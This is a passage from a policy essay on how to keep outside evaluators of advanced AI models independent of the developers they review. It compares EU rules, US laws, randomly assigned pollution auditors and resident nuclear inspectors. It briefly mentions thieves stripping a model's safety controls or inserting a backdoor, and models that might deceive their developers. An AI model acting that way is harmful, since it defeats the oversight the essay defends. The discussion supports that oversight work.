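Under Article 92, experts who want another appointment have an incentive to please the Commission, which may have its own reasons to prefer a mild or a severe report, such as a trade dispute with the United States. That is still an improvement in one respect, because the Commission doesn't sell the model under review. The Article 92 power is also meant for particular investigations, so it can't replace the routine testing that METR or SecureBio does before a release. The EU code's promise not to retaliate gives some protection outside those investigations, but only for models already on the market.

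### Europe's rule for platform researchers

The EU has gone further for researchers who study social media. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a national regulator decide who gets access to the internal data of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Suppose a university team wants to study whether a video app recommends extreme diets to teenagers. The team applies to the regulator for the platform's data, and the regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure, and will publish their results for free. If the project would also help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, the regulator can require the platform to provide the data.

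The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides. The regulator can later end the researchers' access if they no longer meet the conditions, after giving them a chance to respond. The platform can't end their access in response to a finding that its recommendations were harmful.

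This route opened only in October 2025, so researchers have had little time to test it. An older part of Article 40, which covers public data, shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, for three violations that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. A researcher who needed that data could have used up a two-year grant before the Commission issued the fine. In October 2025, the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

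Article 40 covers platforms' data and doesn't give anyone a general right to test an AI model. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator approve a safety study and require the developer to keep the researcher's account open until the study ends. The regulator's job would be harder than under Article 40, because it can inspect a dataset before release, but nobody can know in advance what a model will produce when a researcher tries to break its safeguards.

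### American laws and bills

American states have mostly required developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their assessments of the risks from using models internally and send these summaries to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law gives outside reviewers a right to enter a company or test a model.

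Illinois went further in SB 315, whose annual audits check whether large developers comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), auditors' deep access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the law protects auditors as a group more than it protects any individual auditor.

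The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Illinois could reduce that danger by borrowing the rule for companies that change financial auditors. A developer that replaced its auditor would have to explain why publicly, and the departing auditor could reply.

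The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Shutting out the government's testers would therefore be very costly, but the bill wouldn't guarantee METR or an academic a role in the testing. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

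Until a law like that passes, government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute face a similar problem to private ones. A government can threaten legislation if a developer stops cooperating, but the institute's staff may not want to start that conflict over one report, and might soften a finding to preserve a useful relationship.

### Letting someone else choose the reviewer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because third-party assessments currently come from "company-selected vendors". If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, a reviewer's next job would no longer depend on the company it had criticized.

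A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this could make a large difference. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some plants to get randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less afterward.

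Duflo and colleagues changed the assignment, the pay and the checking together, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, whereas only a few organizations can assess the most advanced models. A clearinghouse with four qualified groups and four developers could at least rotate the groups among the developers on a published schedule.

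### Inspectors whom the company cannot dismiss

Bak-Coleman points to nuclear power as a model for embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access that regular plant employees have, subject to the usual security and safety checks. This is close to what Altman promised evaluators, but the inspectors work for the NRC, so the owner can't remove them for writing a critical report.

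Banking works similarly. According to Charnock and colleagues, the federal agency that supervises national banks keeps examiners permanently on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior examiners also can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency.

American meat plants can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a plant that shut its inspector out would have to stop production. A law could apply the same principle to AI by allowing a developer to train or deploy its most advanced models only while an evaluator had access. The developer would then lose more than the evaluator if access ended. But a shortage of evaluators could also stop the work of a developer that had done nothing wrong.

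A developer worried about particular people could have the right to object to an individual evaluator without being able to refuse the evaluation. International nuclear inspections have a similar compromise. States must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets, but the agency's board can take up the matter if a state's repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff lacks a comparable check by an outside body.

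Inspectors can become too lenient even when the company they inspect can't dismiss them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review by the finance professor David Beim, which found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Companies may also be able to change regulators. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the national bank supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. An AI developer could similarly seek a more lenient reviewer if it could choose between several approved evaluators or move its legal headquarters.

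| Arrangement | Who can end a reviewer's access | On what grounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The developer | Any that its contract allows | Evaluators may have to turn down work |
| Rolling contract with listed grounds | The developer, with an arbitrator for disputes | Long notice, or a serious breach | Developers may refuse to sign |
| Illinois audit | The developer, by hiring a different auditor | Its own choice | Annual fees, and a risk of lenient auditors |
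| Article 92 of the AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission's own decision | Expert staff, and use only in particular cases |
| Article 40 of the DSA | A national regulator | The researcher no longer meets the conditions | Slow applications and enforcement |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC | The agency's own staffing decisions | Permanent public staff at every plant |

### Leaks and theft

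Developers have good reasons to want a quick way to cut off access. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who broke into an evaluator's systems could steal a model, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. They cite *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, that drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The danger becomes more serious as developers expose more of a model's internals to evaluators.

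Attackers have targeted evaluators. In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credits, though the key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

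A developer can respond to such an attack without ending its relationship with the evaluator, by disabling a stolen key within minutes and issuing a new one once the evaluator has fixed the problem. A contract could therefore let the developer suspend any account immediately for security reasons but require it to restore access within a few days or justify the delay to an arbitrator.

Working inside the developer's offices also reduces the risk, because evaluators can use company laptops and leave sensitive material in the building. But the developer can then watch what evaluators read and whom they meet. For some tests, technology may protect both sides. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* quotes three Google DeepMind employees as writing, about one pilot, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

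Evaluators can also leak information by accident or by taking what they know to a competitor. Anthropic cited a related concern when it said its redactions in METR's November report were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Charnock and colleagues suggest making evaluators wait before they can join one of the developer's rivals. They note that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to go straight to a competitor.

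### Cost

A permanent team of evaluators takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh this burden, and note that much of the work overlaps with what a company already does for a new employee. The largest developers can easily support such a team, but a small company with one advanced model might find it much harder. A legal duty could therefore reasonably depend on a developer's size and the risks of its models.

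The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. An organization that keeps four people inside one developer can't send them to test another company's model. If every leading developer had to host permanent teams next year, some organizations would have to abandon their other research or hire inexperienced reviewers, who might miss the most important problems even with secure access.

### Who could remove the evaluators

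David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has complained that evaluators whom developers can't remove would be unaccountable. An evaluator could be incompetent or careless with secrets, or could use its position to campaign against the company. An unelected private group could also gain considerable influence over how fast the industry moves. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the Forum's shared funders strengthens this concern, even though Bak-Coleman worries about evaluators being too friendly to the companies.

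The complaint is strongest against a contract that gives a private organization permanent access and gives nobody the power to end it. It is much weaker against resident nuclear inspectors, because the NRC can discipline or replace them and answers to Congress and the courts. Evaluators can be held accountable even if the developer can't dismiss them, as long as someone else can.

A government agency or an independent panel could decide whether to remove an AI evaluator. The developer would submit a complaint about the evaluator's conduct, such as a leak or a fabricated result, and the agency or panel could order the evaluator's removal after hearing both sides. It would reject a complaint that a report was too harsh, unless the developer could show that the evaluator had been dishonest or grossly careless. The panel's members would also need secure terms of office, since a developer that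 could influence their appointment would regain much of the power it had given up.
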